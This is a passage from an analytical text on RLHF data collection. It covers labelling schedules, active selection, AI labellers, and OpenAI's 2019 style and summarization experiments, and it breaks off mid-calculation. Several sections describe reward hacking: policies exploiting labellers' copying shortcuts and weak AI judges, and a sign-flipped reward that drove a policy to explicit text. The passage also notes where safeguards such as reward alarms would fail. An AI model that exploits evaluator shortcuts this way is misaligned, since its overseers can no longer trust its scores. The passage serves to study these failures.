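The simplest schedule is *offline* collection, where people compare only the base model's outputs and the engineer then trains the policy. The problem is *distribution shift*, meaning that the policy comes to write texts unlike those the reward model learned from. Suppose the association's policy has learned to copy. It now needs comparisons between two copied summaries, one of which leaves out the vote on the rent increase. If the base model rarely copied whole sentences, the offline data will contain few such pairs, and the reward model will have little basis for scoring them.

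*Online* collection deals with this by having people compare the policy's latest outputs while it trains. Ziegler and colleagues set the number of labels they needed before the policy wrote its nth output, out of two million, as

labels(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n ÷ 2,000,000)²)

where N₀ is the number of labels at the start and N is the total. Suppose N₀ is 10,000 and N is 60,000. The system then needs 31,875 labels a quarter of the way through training, 47,500 at the halfway point and 56,875 at three quarters. The schedule puts most of the labelling early, when a label can still affect much of the run. If the labellers fell behind, training paused. The system trained the reward model at the start and retrained it 19 times, each time from scratch on all the labels so far.

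This schedule depended on fast answers. OpenAI reports that labels typically came back about 30 minutes after an output was generated, which left little time to check the work. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished. The test questions used outputs from the base model, so they also became easier to tell apart from the real questions as the policy changed. A labeller who noticed could answer the tests carefully and hurry through the rest.

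Online collection made little difference to the style tasks. For summaries, labellers preferred the online policy to the offline one on 65 per cent of news articles and 64 per cent of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit). The online policy also scored about three points higher on ROUGE for news, a gap that Ziegler and colleagues say may be largely noise. The same pool of labellers made the comparisons and judged the results, so the online policy could have won by adapting better to their habits.

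The result also doesn't show how well slower labelling would have worked. The researchers initially believed that online collection would be crucial, so they collected even the offline labels under the fast-turnaround requirement. Both policies therefore learned from hurried labels, and the comparison tests only the effect of when people saw the outputs.

The researchers concluded that they should collect comparisons in *batches*. The engineer gathers a large batch, trains the reward model, trains the policy with the reward model fixed, and then gathers another batch from the new policy. Labels can take days to come back, which leaves time to check them before use. Batches also make faults easier to find. In the online system, a bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training could break the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it.

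Faults can go unnoticed for a while even when comparisons are collected in batches. In the music experiment, every tune was getting a reward of −1. The cause was OpenAI's fixed penalty for a missing full stop, because the notation used for the tunes rarely contains one. The experimenter worked this out by rereading the paper.

Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches in 2020, calling the method "offline". Their successive reward models learned from about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons, with each set including all the earlier ones. To check whether labellers' standards were drifting, they repeated one type of comparison in most batches, between their imitation-trained model and the reference summaries, and the results stayed roughly constant. Their labellers agreed with the researchers much more often than the 2019 labellers had, but the team had also changed how it trained and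 supervised labellers, so the improvement can't be attributed to batching alone.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared the schedules at Google DeepMind using a model with nine billion parameters. Their batched version retrained after every 25,600 choices, and their online version updated both networks after every 64. They note that smaller batches improve the policy but require more retraining. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their best online method matched offline training on 200,000, and they extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million choices. The choices came from a large reward model rather than people. Since it has no delay or fatigue, we can learn little from the experiment about the quality problems that led OpenAI to give up online collection.

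### Choosing which comparisons to buy

*Active selection* means choosing which outputs to compare in order to learn more from each label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the statistics review, not Lambert's textbook of the same title) treats this as designing an experiment under a budget. The engineer can choose both what to ask and who answers, with the aim of improving the reward model as much as possible with each new question. Collecting labels in batches suits this approach because the engineer can pick a whole set of questions from the latest policy's outputs before sending any out.

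Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models answer each request. A reward model with several output heads scored the answers, and the spread between the heads' scores measured the uncertainty. One of their methods then chose the pair with the largest plausible quality gap, given that uncertainty. This kind of selection matched or beat earlier ways of building comparison datasets with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. Their methods also did better than choosing the pair the reward model was least sure about. Close pairs are hard for people too. In the 2020 project, labellers agreed with researchers from about 65 per cent of the time, for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent, for the best labellers on the easiest.

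*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks the requests on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then the pairs with the widest gap in implied reward. This gave no consistent advantage over picking pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. The method did help one small model, Gemma-2B, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random selection.

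The two results may differ because the studies selected from different kinds of answers. Melikidze and colleagues used answers from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues used answers from one policy, which were probably more alike. The association's situation would resemble that of Oh and colleagues if it sampled only from its own policy.

The value of active selection also depends on the price of a label. Avoiding 50,000 of 60,000 comparisons would save $65,000 at $1.30 each, but only about $1,000 at two cents each. Melikidze et al. and Oh et al. both used AI labels, as is usual for experiments on this scale, so the saving on human labels, where it would matter most, is still untested.

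### AI labellers and their shortcuts

Banerjee and colleagues compared what the same money buys from people and from an AI labeller. For summaries, $100 pays for 76 human comparisons or more than 5,000 AI ones. They trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on each kind of data. On general helpfulness, the models trained on AI labels made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars. Human data produced better results for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summaries, human data never matched AI-labelled data. For example, an AI judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summaries to the reference ones up to 72 per cent of the time after training on AI-labelled data, and 59 per cent of the time after training on $13,000 of human data.

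These results don't show that the AI made better choices than people. Stiennon and colleagues had collected the human comparisons, using summaries written by Reddit users and 2020 models. The AI labeller compared summaries written by a much newer model. Since training included imitating the chosen summaries, the newer model's better writing could explain much of the difference. The final judge was also an AI model, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

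AI labellers have shortcuts of their own. Banerjee and colleagues list two known ones, favouring an answer because of its position and favouring longer answers. To reduce the first, they had the AI judge each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and took the majority vote. The repeated judging accounted for about $2,112 of the $2,124 cost of the AI-labelled summaries. It doesn't reduce the bias towards longer answers, because changing the order doesn't change which answer is longer. On summaries, the judge's votes matched its own majority 88 per cent of the time, but this consistency doesn't show that the judge is unbiased, since one that always picked the longer summary would match its own majority every time.

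A policy can exploit a weak AI judge just as it can a labeller's habit. When Oh and colleagues trained policies on the choices of DeBERTa, a small older network, the policies often won more than 90 per cent of the comparisons that DeBERTa judged, but some lost more than 10 points of accuracy on standard tests of general ability. Even a strong model may judge poorly on an unfamiliar kind of task. *MM-RLHF* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was significantly worse than human experts at comparing answers about images and other media.

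Developers can also combine human and AI labels, but the benefit depends on how they do it. Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between human and AI comparisons, and training on the mixture did no better on average than training on the best single source. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people verified a couple of per cent of the comparisons and an automatic process curated the rest. Its developers credit the human verification with most of the improvement.

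## Stylistic continuation: a task that needed few comparisons

OpenAI's style tasks needed one twelfth as many comparisons as summarization, and each comparison was quicker to make. A labeller choosing between four continuations reads at most 160 tokens, or about 120 words, while four summaries and their source can total 800 tokens. At 240 words a minute, 5,000 comparisons of continuations take about 42 hours, roughly one person's working week.

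The starting model also made the task easier. Before collecting any comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus, so the base model could already continue a novel in suitable prose, and the comparisons only had to change its style.

### A simulated labeller

Ziegler and colleagues first tested the method on a task where they knew the true reward. In place of a human labeller, they used the Amazon-review network that also supplied the reward in the test without a KL penalty. The reward for a text was the log odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gave to "positive". A text with a p of 50 per cent scores 0, and one with a p of 88 per cent scores 2. Given four continuations, the simulated labeller always picked the one with the highest score.

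The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They trained some policies directly on the classifier's score, and others on a reward model that had seen only the simulated labeller's picks. With 20,000 to 60,000 picks, the policies trained on the reward model did nearly as well as those trained on the classifier's score. Early in training, policies sometimes improved faster with the reward model than with the classifier's score, which Christiano and colleagues had also seen.

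The simulated test needed more comparisons than the 5,000 that people later supplied, even though its labeller never got tired or changed its mind. It had a harder target, which was to match a policy with unlimited access to the classifier. The human test measured how often people preferred one policy's text to another's, and a policy can be preferred most of the time well before it reaches the highest possible score. The human test also used the larger GPT-2.

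### People as labellers

For the happy continuations, labellers had to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood that the events implied. They had to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. For the descriptive continuations, they judged how many physical details the text contained and how vivid they were. Labellers also learned from about 50 comparisons made by the researchers (elsewhere the paper gives the number as about 100), so the written instructions don't completely define either task.

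To make the task feel natural, the researchers chose excerpts that began and ended at a full stop. They also cut each continuation at a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens.

In one excerpt, three characters walk up to a police-station counter where a constable is studying some papers. One of the base model's continuations begins "May we speak to the police officer, sir?" The policy trained for happiness on 5,000 comparisons wrote "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them". In another excerpt, a woman called Ailia looks behind her to check that nobody is following. The base model continued "There were no signs of anyone", and the policy trained for description wrote "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." Nobody called Kaya appears in the excerpt, but labellers had no instructions to look for that kind of error.

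For the final evaluation, the researchers took 1,024 excerpts, had two models continue each one, and counted which model's text a majority of three labellers preferred. These are the win rates of the policy trained on 5,000 offline comparisons:

| Opponent | Happy | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained on the review classifier | 77% | not tested |
| Policy trained on 20,000 offline comparisons | 48% | 47% |
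| Policy trained on 5,000 online comparisons | 50% | 48% |

A sample of 1,024 leaves an uncertainty of about three percentage points either way, so the last two rows show no clear benefit from quadrupling the labels or collecting them online. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty. Ziegler and colleagues thought these differences were the largest source of variation but had no estimate of them, so they omitted error bars.

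The smallest sufficient number of comparisons is also uncertain. The researchers conclude that 2,500 were enough for happy text and 5,000 for descriptive text. Their descriptive policy based on 2,500 comparisons did badly, but they attribute this to chance in the reinforcement learning.

The samples suggest why the review classifier was a poor substitute for people. In a tense scene between Ailia and Gunnar, the policy trained on the classifier wrote "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it," which is positive but sounds like a customer's review. The policy trained on human comparisons wrote that Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back.

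### Why 5,000 comparisons were enough

One likely reason, which Ziegler and colleagues suggest, is that a language model can already distinguish happy text from unhappy text before anyone labels anything. They cite *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, yet one of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was positive. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.3 per cent of a set of film reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised the figure only to 92.9. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, the network wrote mostly positive reviews, and when they fixed it at a negative value, it wrote mostly negative ones.

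Such a network needs few labels because the labels only have to identify something it has already learned. On one set of film-review sentences, Radford and colleagues needed about a dozen labelled examples to match some earlier systems trained on the full dataset. On business reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten examples and then rose by little more than one point, however many they added. The style policies levelled off similarly after 5,000 comparisons.

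That network had an older design than GPT-2 and was trained only on product reviews. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, examined the smallest GPT-2 and some similar models. These models represent each token as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers took the points for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters, and drew a line from one cluster to the other. Positive and negative words in ordinary web text lay towards opposite ends of this line. As the researchers moved the model's internal numbers along the line, its completions of an enthusiastic film review became steadily more negative.

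If sentiment lies mostly along one direction, a reward model's linear head has to learn little more from the comparisons than which way that direction points.

Later work complicates this picture. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, found that the first four of the small model's 12 layers detect the sentiment of words largely regardless of context, while the last four do most of the processing of negation and sarcasm. A reward head takes its input from the last layer, so it should have access to both. But *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) reports that in Meta's Llama models, sentiment is easiest to read from the middle layers, and the last token isn't always the best one to read it from. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote positive and negative versions of the same events. In three newer models,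 one shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared difference between the representations of the two versions in a typical pair. Some of the remainder depended on tone and intended reader, which may help explain why a classifier trained on product reviews was a poor guide to happiness in novels.

These studies are about sentiment, and there is less evidence for descriptiveness. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) trained models on separate kinds of preference with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small number of added weights. Training on a preference for concise answers made answers 60 per cent shorter. The paper suggests that this light training probably suits preferences about style better than those about accuracy. Style in general may therefore need little training, but none of these studies measured vividness.

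The KL penalty also reduced what the labels had to teach, since it kept the text coherent and on topic.

The stylistic tasks may also have needed few comparisons because a labeller's quick impression is close to the criterion itself, though OpenAI did not test this. A labeller who reads a sentence and finds it cheerful has nearly finished judging it, so hurrying does less harm than it does with a summary. The printed samples fit this explanation. Seven of the nine happy continuations from the 5,000-comparison policy mention a smile, and none of the base model's nine do. Perhaps labellers simply picked whichever text mentioned a smile. That would be a shortcut, but text that mentions smiles is usually happy, so the policy would still mostly do what the researchers wanted.

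### Noisy labels and familiar judges

The labellers' disagreement is evidence against this inference. On the happiness task, two labellers picked the same continuation only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random picks. If happiness were obvious at a glance, they should have agreed more often. Higher agreement was possible, since two of the researchers agreed 62 per cent of the time.

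The agreement figure is less damaging than it looks, because the researchers measured it on continuations from the base model. Four of those may all be fairly neutral, so the labeller has to choose among near-equals. The difference between base-model text and text full of smiles is much easier to see.

An agreement of 38 per cent also leaves room for a real common preference. Suppose every question has one favourite, which each labeller picks with probability q, and the other picks fall evenly on the remaining three. Two labellers then agree with probability

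q² + (1 − q)² ÷ 3

which is 0.38 when q is about 0.56. Each labeller would be picking the favourite more than twice as often as chance.

Training can pick up an even weaker preference. Suppose one of the four continuations in every question mentions a smile, and labellers pick it 30 per cent of the time instead of the 25 per cent expected by chance. Over 5,000 questions they pick it about 1,500 times, compared with 1,250 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 31. The preference is clear in the total even if it is barely visible in any one labeller's work. Training can pick up a shortcut that has nothing to do with quality in the same way.

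The win rates have another weakness, which OpenAI acknowledges: the labellers who had trained the policies also judged them. This matters especially for the 77 per cent win rate against the classifier's policy, because only one of the two policies had been trained on the judges' own preferences. The researchers regularly judged outputs themselves during the project, but they were uneasy about publishing those results and omitted them for the style tasks. Readers have to rely on the samples, which do look happier and more descriptive.

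Huang and colleagues rebuilt the style experiments in 2023 and got learning curves nearly identical to those from OpenAI's code, despite having to replace some lost or damaged data. This makes it less likely that the original results came from a lucky run or a hidden trick in the code. But the curves track measures such as the reward model's score and the distance from the base model, not judgments from a new group of people.

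The rebuild also showed that results depend heavily on details other than the labels. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two software libraries, implement the same training algorithm slightly differently. PyTorch's version made bigger changes to a larger GPT-2 early in training than TensorFlow's did, and in one sentiment run the KL reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6.

### The reversed reward

The coding error that produced a policy writing only sexually explicit text came from a *refactor*, a reorganization of code that is supposed to leave its behaviour unchanged. Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script, retells it as one researcher's typo in a minus sign, which created an "evil AI". The policy was only getting better at the goal in the code. That goal should have been to maximize

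r − β log(policy ÷ base)

Reversing the whole expression would give −r + β log(policy ÷ base), which rewards straying from the base model and so leads to gibberish. The actual policy stayed fluent. OpenAI doesn't print the faulty code, but this outcome makes sense if the penalty's sign changed twice and so ended up where it started:

−r − β log(policy ÷ base)

Under this formula, the best policy writes fluent text that labellers would rate as badly as possible, which under their instructions meant explicit text.

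The penalty didn't prevent this because explicit text isn't especially rare in fiction. Suppose the base model writes it once in 1,000 continuations. A policy that writes only explicit continuations, in the same relative proportions as the base model, has a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. That is within the 10 nats the researchers allowed for happy continuations.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller stop the training, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any assembly-line worker stop production. This would work in an online run, where labellers see new outputs throughout training. The style tasks needed only offline runs, in which nobody reads the policy's text during training unless an engineer arranges it.

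An automatic alarm could also have caught the error, because the base model's outputs had an average reward of 0 and a reversed run would push the average far below that. The engineer would need to record the reward model's score separately, since the quantity the faulty code was maximizing would rise as usual.

Neither safeguard would work against a shortcut that the labellers share. The reward model's score rises as the policy learns the shortcut, so the alarm would not go off. The labellers who could stop the process would see no reason to, because they like what they are reading.

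## Summarization: why the models copied whole sentences

The labellers who trained OpenAI's summarization policies preferred the policies' summaries to ones that people had written. This worried the researchers more than it pleased them, because the policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers may have taken a shortcut that favoured copied text. But the instructions may also have favoured copying, the starting model may have been too weak to paraphrase, and the human-written summaries may have been poor. All four explanations could be true at once, but each would lead to slightly different results.

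### What the policies copied

For each dataset, Ziegler and colleagues trained three kinds of model that matter here. The *main policy* started from the base model and learned from 60,000 comparisons, without reference summaries. The *imitation-trained model* learned to reproduce the reference summaries and used no comparisons. The *combined policy* started from the imitation-trained model and learned from 60,000 comparisons.

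OpenAI published the percentage of each model's sentences that don't appear in the source, so the percentage copied is 100 minus that figure. The researchers also read 30 summaries per model from each dataset and counted a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it.

| | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
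| Base model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation-trained model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Main policy | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Combined policy | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Reference summaries | 1% | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The copying measure ignores punctuation and capital letters but counts a sentence with one changed word as new, so the real amount of borrowing was higher. The accuracy counts are rough because the samples are small. With 26 accurate summaries out of 30, the true rate could be from about 70 to 95 per cent.

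The main policy was selective about copying the opening. On Reddit, 28.3 per cent of its summaries began with the first three words of the post, but this fell to 0.2 per cent for posts that opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hey" or "okay". On news, the rate fell from 77.6 per cent to 1.4 per cent for articles with a colon in the first three words, such as one that began "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown". Ziegler and colleagues called the policies "smart copiers" for this reason. They add that the base model also avoided these openings (its rate on news fell from 10.4 per cent to 1.0). The reward model may therefore have taught the policy only to copy, while the tendency to skip these openings came from the base model.

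In the human evaluation, which again used 1,024 texts per dataset and a majority of three labellers, the main policy beat the reference summaries on 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. It lost to lead-3, winning only 45 per cent of the time on Reddit and 40 per cent on news. (The figure of 64 per cent for online over offline collection on Reddit comes from the same table of results, so it is probably more reliable than the 71 per cent in the paper's introduction.)

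### One article and its summaries

One of the news articles is about Solar Impulse 2, an experimental plane that was trying to fly around the world without fuel. It had landed in the Chinese city of Chongqing for what should have been one night, and bad weather had kept it there for two and a half weeks. Two pilots, Bertrand Piccard and Andre Borschberg, were taking turns to fly it, supported by a team of more than 60 people. Ziegler and colleagues print five summaries:

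- *Reference summary:* the solar plane "is stuck in China", and it "attempts to prove the power of renewable energy".
- *Base model:* "The plane has been grounded in China for two weeks because of bad weather."
- *Imitation-trained model:* three short sentences, which report that the weather has grounded the plane, that it left Abu Dhabi on March 9, and that it "is trying to prove the power of renewable energy".
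- *Main policy:* the first two sentences of the article, word for word. They name the plane, explain what it was attempting, and report the planned overnight stop and the long delay.
- *Combined policy:* four sentences, including "The team, which includes Bertrand Piccard, is taking turns flying the single-seater."

The combined policy's summary is wrong, because only the two pilots took turns. Ziegler and colleagues report that the models that paraphrased often made this kind of error, swapping names or merging sentences so that the result was false. The base model's summary is nearly right but does not identify the plane.

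The main policy's summary is copied but good, so a labeller could read the article carefully, consider all five summaries, and pick it. Lead-3 would probably have produced the same text here, because the researchers cut it to the same length as the models' summaries and the article's third sentence is too long to fit. On an article like this, a labeller who only looks for copied text and one who judges quality will make the same choice, so we can't tell from their choices which of them took the shortcut.

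Copying works less well on some Reddit posts. One post argues that nobody yet knows why a voting machine's count differed from the official one. To illustrate, the writer imagines a machine that shows 120 votes when officials reported 100. The main policy's summary consists entirely of text copied from the post, including this example, but it leaves out the "E.g." that introduced the example, so a reader would take the numbers as facts. The summary also breaks off mid-sentence and never states the main point, that nobody can draw conclusions until someone has investigated the machines.

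### Copying as an easy way to be accurate

Labellers received short instructions. For Reddit posts, they had to read the text and select the best summary. The instructions listed three merits: being useful and good overall, reporting the important points correctly, and being understandable by itself. The only fault listed was adding information that the text doesn't contain. The instructions for news articles added a second fault, including quotations that don't appear word for word in the article.

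Nothing in these instructions penalizes copying, and the rule about quotations favours it. The instructions do mention important points, so a labeller who followed them should have rejected a copied summary that missed those points. But the list of faults includes invention and not omission. Ziegler and colleagues write that they also told labellers to penalize redundancy, though the printed instructions don't mention it. Labellers may have learned this from the example comparisons the researchers supplied.

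Even a careful labeller would have rewarded copying under these rules. Suppose a labeller sees one copied summary, which is accurate, and three summaries from the base model, each with a 20 per cent chance of being accurate (6 out of 30). The labeller considers only accuracy and picks at random among the accurate summaries. In 51 per cent of cases (0.8³), all three base-model summaries are inaccurate and the labeller must pick the copied one. The copied summary also wins some of the ties, so it is chosen 74 per cent of the time in total, compared with 25 per cent for a random pick. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to give copied text a high score, although the labeller took no shortcut and never checked for copying.

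We can test how far accuracy goes by extending this idea to the final evaluation. Suppose that labellers comparing two summaries choose the accurate one, and pick at random if both or neither are accurate. If a is the share of the main policy's summaries that are accurate and b is the share of its opponent's, the main policy wins with probability

a(1 − b) + ½(ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)) = ½ + ½(a − b)

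The table compares this prediction with the actual win rates. It assumes that the reference summaries and lead-3 are always accurate.

| Opponent of the main policy | Reddit, predicted | Reddit, actual | News, predicted | News, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83% | 96% | 88% | 91% |
| Imitation-trained model | 80% | 97% | 67% | 80% |
| Combined policy | 75% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| Lead-3 | 43% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
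| Reference summaries | 43% | 96% | 48% | 84% |

The predictions could easily be off by five points or more, because each accuracy count comes from only 30 summaries. Even so, accuracy accounts for more than half of the main policy's lead over each of the other models. It also predicts the narrow loss to lead-3 on Reddit almost exactly.

The prediction fails badly for the reference summaries. If these were accurate, labellers who cared only about accuracy would have slightly preferred them. Ziegler and colleagues also concluded that the ease of being accurate could not explain everything. Even if every reference summary on Reddit had contained an error, the formula would give the main policy 93 per cent, which is still too low. So accuracy explains why a policy trained on these comparisons would learn to copy, but something else must explain why labellers liked copied sentences so much more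 than summaries written by people.

### A starting model that paraphrased badly

Copying had a large advantage in the example only because the base model's summaries were usually wrong. Labellers have less reason to prefer copies when a model can paraphrase accurately. The combined policy can be used to test this because it started from a model that had already learned from human-written summaries.

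The news results fit this explanation. The imitation-trained model was accurate in 19 of 30 news summaries. At that rate, the careful labeller in the four-summary example would pick the copied summary 39 per cent of the time instead of 74. That is still more than chance, so training should increase copying, but by less. The share of copied sentences rose from 16 per cent to 30, while the main policy's rose from 8 per cent to 98.

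The Reddit results are harder to explain this way. Only 8 of the imitation-trained model's 30 Reddit summaries were accurate, barely better than the base model's 6. In the example, a copied summary would still win 67 per cent of the time. Both models also copied at about the same low rate before they learned from comparisons, yet afterwards the main policy copied 71 per cent of its sentences and the combined policy only 6 per cent.

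The paper doesn't explain this difference. One possibility, which nobody measured, is that imitation made long runs of copied sentences very unlikely, even though the two models copied single sentences about equally often. The KL penalty would then have heavily penalized the combined policy for starting to copy whole summaries.

Imitation reduced copying, but labellers preferred the main policy to the combined policy on 80 per cent of Reddit posts and 74 per cent of news articles. The combined policy scored higher on ROUGE. On news, its average over three versions of the measure was 31.6, compared with 28.7 for the main policy. The comparisons also did little to improve accuracy when the model was not copying. The number of accurate summaries rose from 8 to 11 out of 30 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news, changes small enough to be chance.

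Later measurements support the idea that labellers find copying more attractive when the model is weak. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, each pair written by the same model, and checked how often labellers preferred the summary that borrowed more from the post, measured by the share of its word pairs that also occur in the post in the same order. Labellers chose that summary 58 per cent of the time when the model was imitation-trained and had 1.3 billion parameters, and 56 per cent when it was imitation-trained and had 6.7 billion. After the larger model had also learned from comparisons, the figure fell to 53 per cent, which is close to chance.

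When the researchers themselves compared summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they chose the one with more copied text 62 per cent of the time, give or take four points. They knew what they were looking for and had no reason to rush, so some of the preference for copying was probably sensible, given what the model wrote when it didn't copy.

The 2020 policies also copied far less. After the larger imitation-trained model learned from comparisons, the share of copied word pairs in its Reddit summaries fell from 49 to 46 per cent. For the smaller model, the share rose from 49 to 53 per cent. The 2020 project used models larger than GPT-2, started all its policies from imitation, and supervised its labellers much more closely. We can't tell how much each of these changes contributed to the reduction in copying.

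### Weak reference summaries

OpenAI reports that in 2019 the researchers found the human-written reference summaries accurate, and better than the copied ones at capturing the overall message. That makes the 96 per cent win over the human summaries more surprising.

A year later, several of the same researchers changed their minds about the news articles. Stiennon and colleagues asked their own, closely supervised labellers to rate summaries from 1 to 7. Lead-3 averaged 6.23 and the reference summaries 5.54. Some of this gap came from length, because lead-3 averaged 475 characters and the references 314, and longer summaries cover more. Among lead-3 summaries, each extra 100 characters went with a rating about 0.34 higher. Adjusting for the extra 161 characters lowers lead-3's expected rating by about 0.55, to 5.68, which is still slightly above the references.

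The researchers then checked whether the labellers had made a mistake. Labellers had rated lead-3 at least three points above the reference in 20 of 143 cases (the reverse happened in seven). The researchers read the labellers' explanations for these 20 cases and agreed with them. Thirteen of the 20 references left out a key point from the article, and ten included information that the article didn't contain.

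Both faults arise because the references in this dataset are the "highlights" that news sites print beside an article. Editors often write these for readers who have already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. For example, one article is about a Dutch technology firm that hired a pair of pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference describes the robots as made from old car parts by the artist Giles Walker, with CCTV cameras for heads, but doesn't mention the firm or the event. Labellers gave the reference an overall rating of 3 and gave lead-3, which describes the firm and the event, a 7.

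The 2019 set-up probably made the references look even worse. Ziegler and colleagues cut every article to 500 tokens, and many were longer than that. They made the cut at a line break so the task would feel natural to labellers, which suggests labellers saw only the shortened version. A highlight about the part that was cut would then have looked like an invention, and labellers had instructions to treat inventions as a fault.

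Poor references can therefore explain much of the news result without any shortcut, but they can't easily explain the Reddit result. In 2019, labellers preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries on 97 per cent of Reddit posts. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that simple extractive summaries of Reddit posts did poorly. On the three posts for which they print ratings, *lead-2*, which copies the first two sentences, got overall ratings of 3, 1 and 2, while the references got 6, 6 and 7. One of these posts is a complaint about a boyfriend who neglects his studies and his girlfriend to play a video game, but its first two sentences greet the readers and say that the relationship has been great.

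This comparison may be unfair to copying because lead-2 is shorter than lead-3. The 2020 reward models give some idea of how lead-3 would have done. The smaller one scored the reference above lead-3 in 63 per cent of cases, and the larger one did so in 56 per cent. By that standard, lead-3 is a reasonable summary of many Reddit posts, but it wins far less than 97 per cent of the time.

The two projects also used different references. The 2019 researchers used Reddit summaries without filtering them. In one of their examples, the writer of a long, thoughtful post about the musician Emma Blackery summarized it as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The 2020 team had noticed that summaries shorter than 16 tokens were usually bad. They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and removed some for other reasons, such as profanity. The main 2019 policy lost reward unless its summary had a line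 break between the 55th and 75th token, so its summaries were often much longer than the references.

But bad references like Emma's can't explain all of the 97 per cent. The 2020 team had 287,790 posts left after removing unsuitable ones, and 43 per cent of them (123,169) had a summary that passed the further checks. Suppose the same share of the 2019 references would have passed. The references won only 3 per cent of the comparisons, so even if the better references earned all of those wins, lead-3 must have beaten them about 93 per cent of the time. Lead-3's greater length may have helped it, and the 2020 posts were on different subjects, about two thirds of them relationships. But a difference this large suggests that the 2019 labellers were also judging by a different standard.

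### Labellers who checked for copies

The researchers suspected that labellers wanted to work fast. OpenAI describes the rule labellers may have used as "if the summary copies, then select it." A labeller who follows this rule doesn't have to understand the text or decide which points matter.

The rule correctly predicts that both lead-3 and the main policy would beat the reference summaries on both datasets, since references almost never contain a whole copied sentence. It is less accurate about how lead-3 would do against the main policy. On news, 98 per cent of the main policy's sentences were copies, so a labeller who only looked for copying should have found the two nearly equal. On Reddit, 29 per cent of the policy's sentences were new, so lead-3 should have won easily. But lead-3 won 60 per cent of the time on news and only 55 per cent on Reddit, so the labellers must have been responding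 to something besides copying. On news, they may have noticed that the opening sentences contain the main facts.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest only that some labellers checked for copying, but we can estimate how common the habit would have to be. On Reddit, a majority of three labellers preferred lead-3 to the reference 97 per cent of the time. If labellers judge independently, each must prefer lead-3 about 90 per cent of the time to produce that result. If labellers who don't check for copying are split evenly between the two summaries, about 80 per cent of the judgments must come from checking for copying. On news, where lead-3 won 89 per cent of the time, the figure is about 60 per cent. The habit could be less common if the other labellers also had good reasons to prefer lead-3, which is likely for news and for the worst of the Reddit references.

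The best direct evidence about the labellers is how often they agreed with one another and with the researchers. After the experiments, Ziegler and colleagues took 100 questions from each of two tasks. Five labellers had already answered each question, and two researchers then answered them too. Each question offered four outputs from the base model, and the table shows how often two people picked the same one.

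| Who picked | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |
| Random picks | 25% | 25% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38 and 46 per cent as the agreement between researchers and labellers. In the table, these are the figures for pairs of labellers. The table is more likely to be right, because it separates the different kinds of pair.)

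On happy continuations, labellers agreed with the researchers somewhat more than with one another, as we would expect if everyone was looking for the same thing and the researchers were more consistent about it. But on summaries, labellers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as we would expect if they shared a rule that the researchers didn't use.

The evidence is weak, though. The paper doesn't define "±", but it probably means the standard error. One hundred questions with two researchers each give 100 pairs, and the standard error of 61 per cent measured on 100 pairs is 4.9 points, which matches the ±5 in the table. If the other figures are standard errors too, the eight-point gap on summaries is about 1.5 times its standard error, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in seven.

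A slightly different calculation makes the case look stronger. Suppose again that every question has one favourite output and that other picks fall evenly on the remaining three. If a labeller picks the favourite with probability q and a researcher with probability s, the two agree with probability

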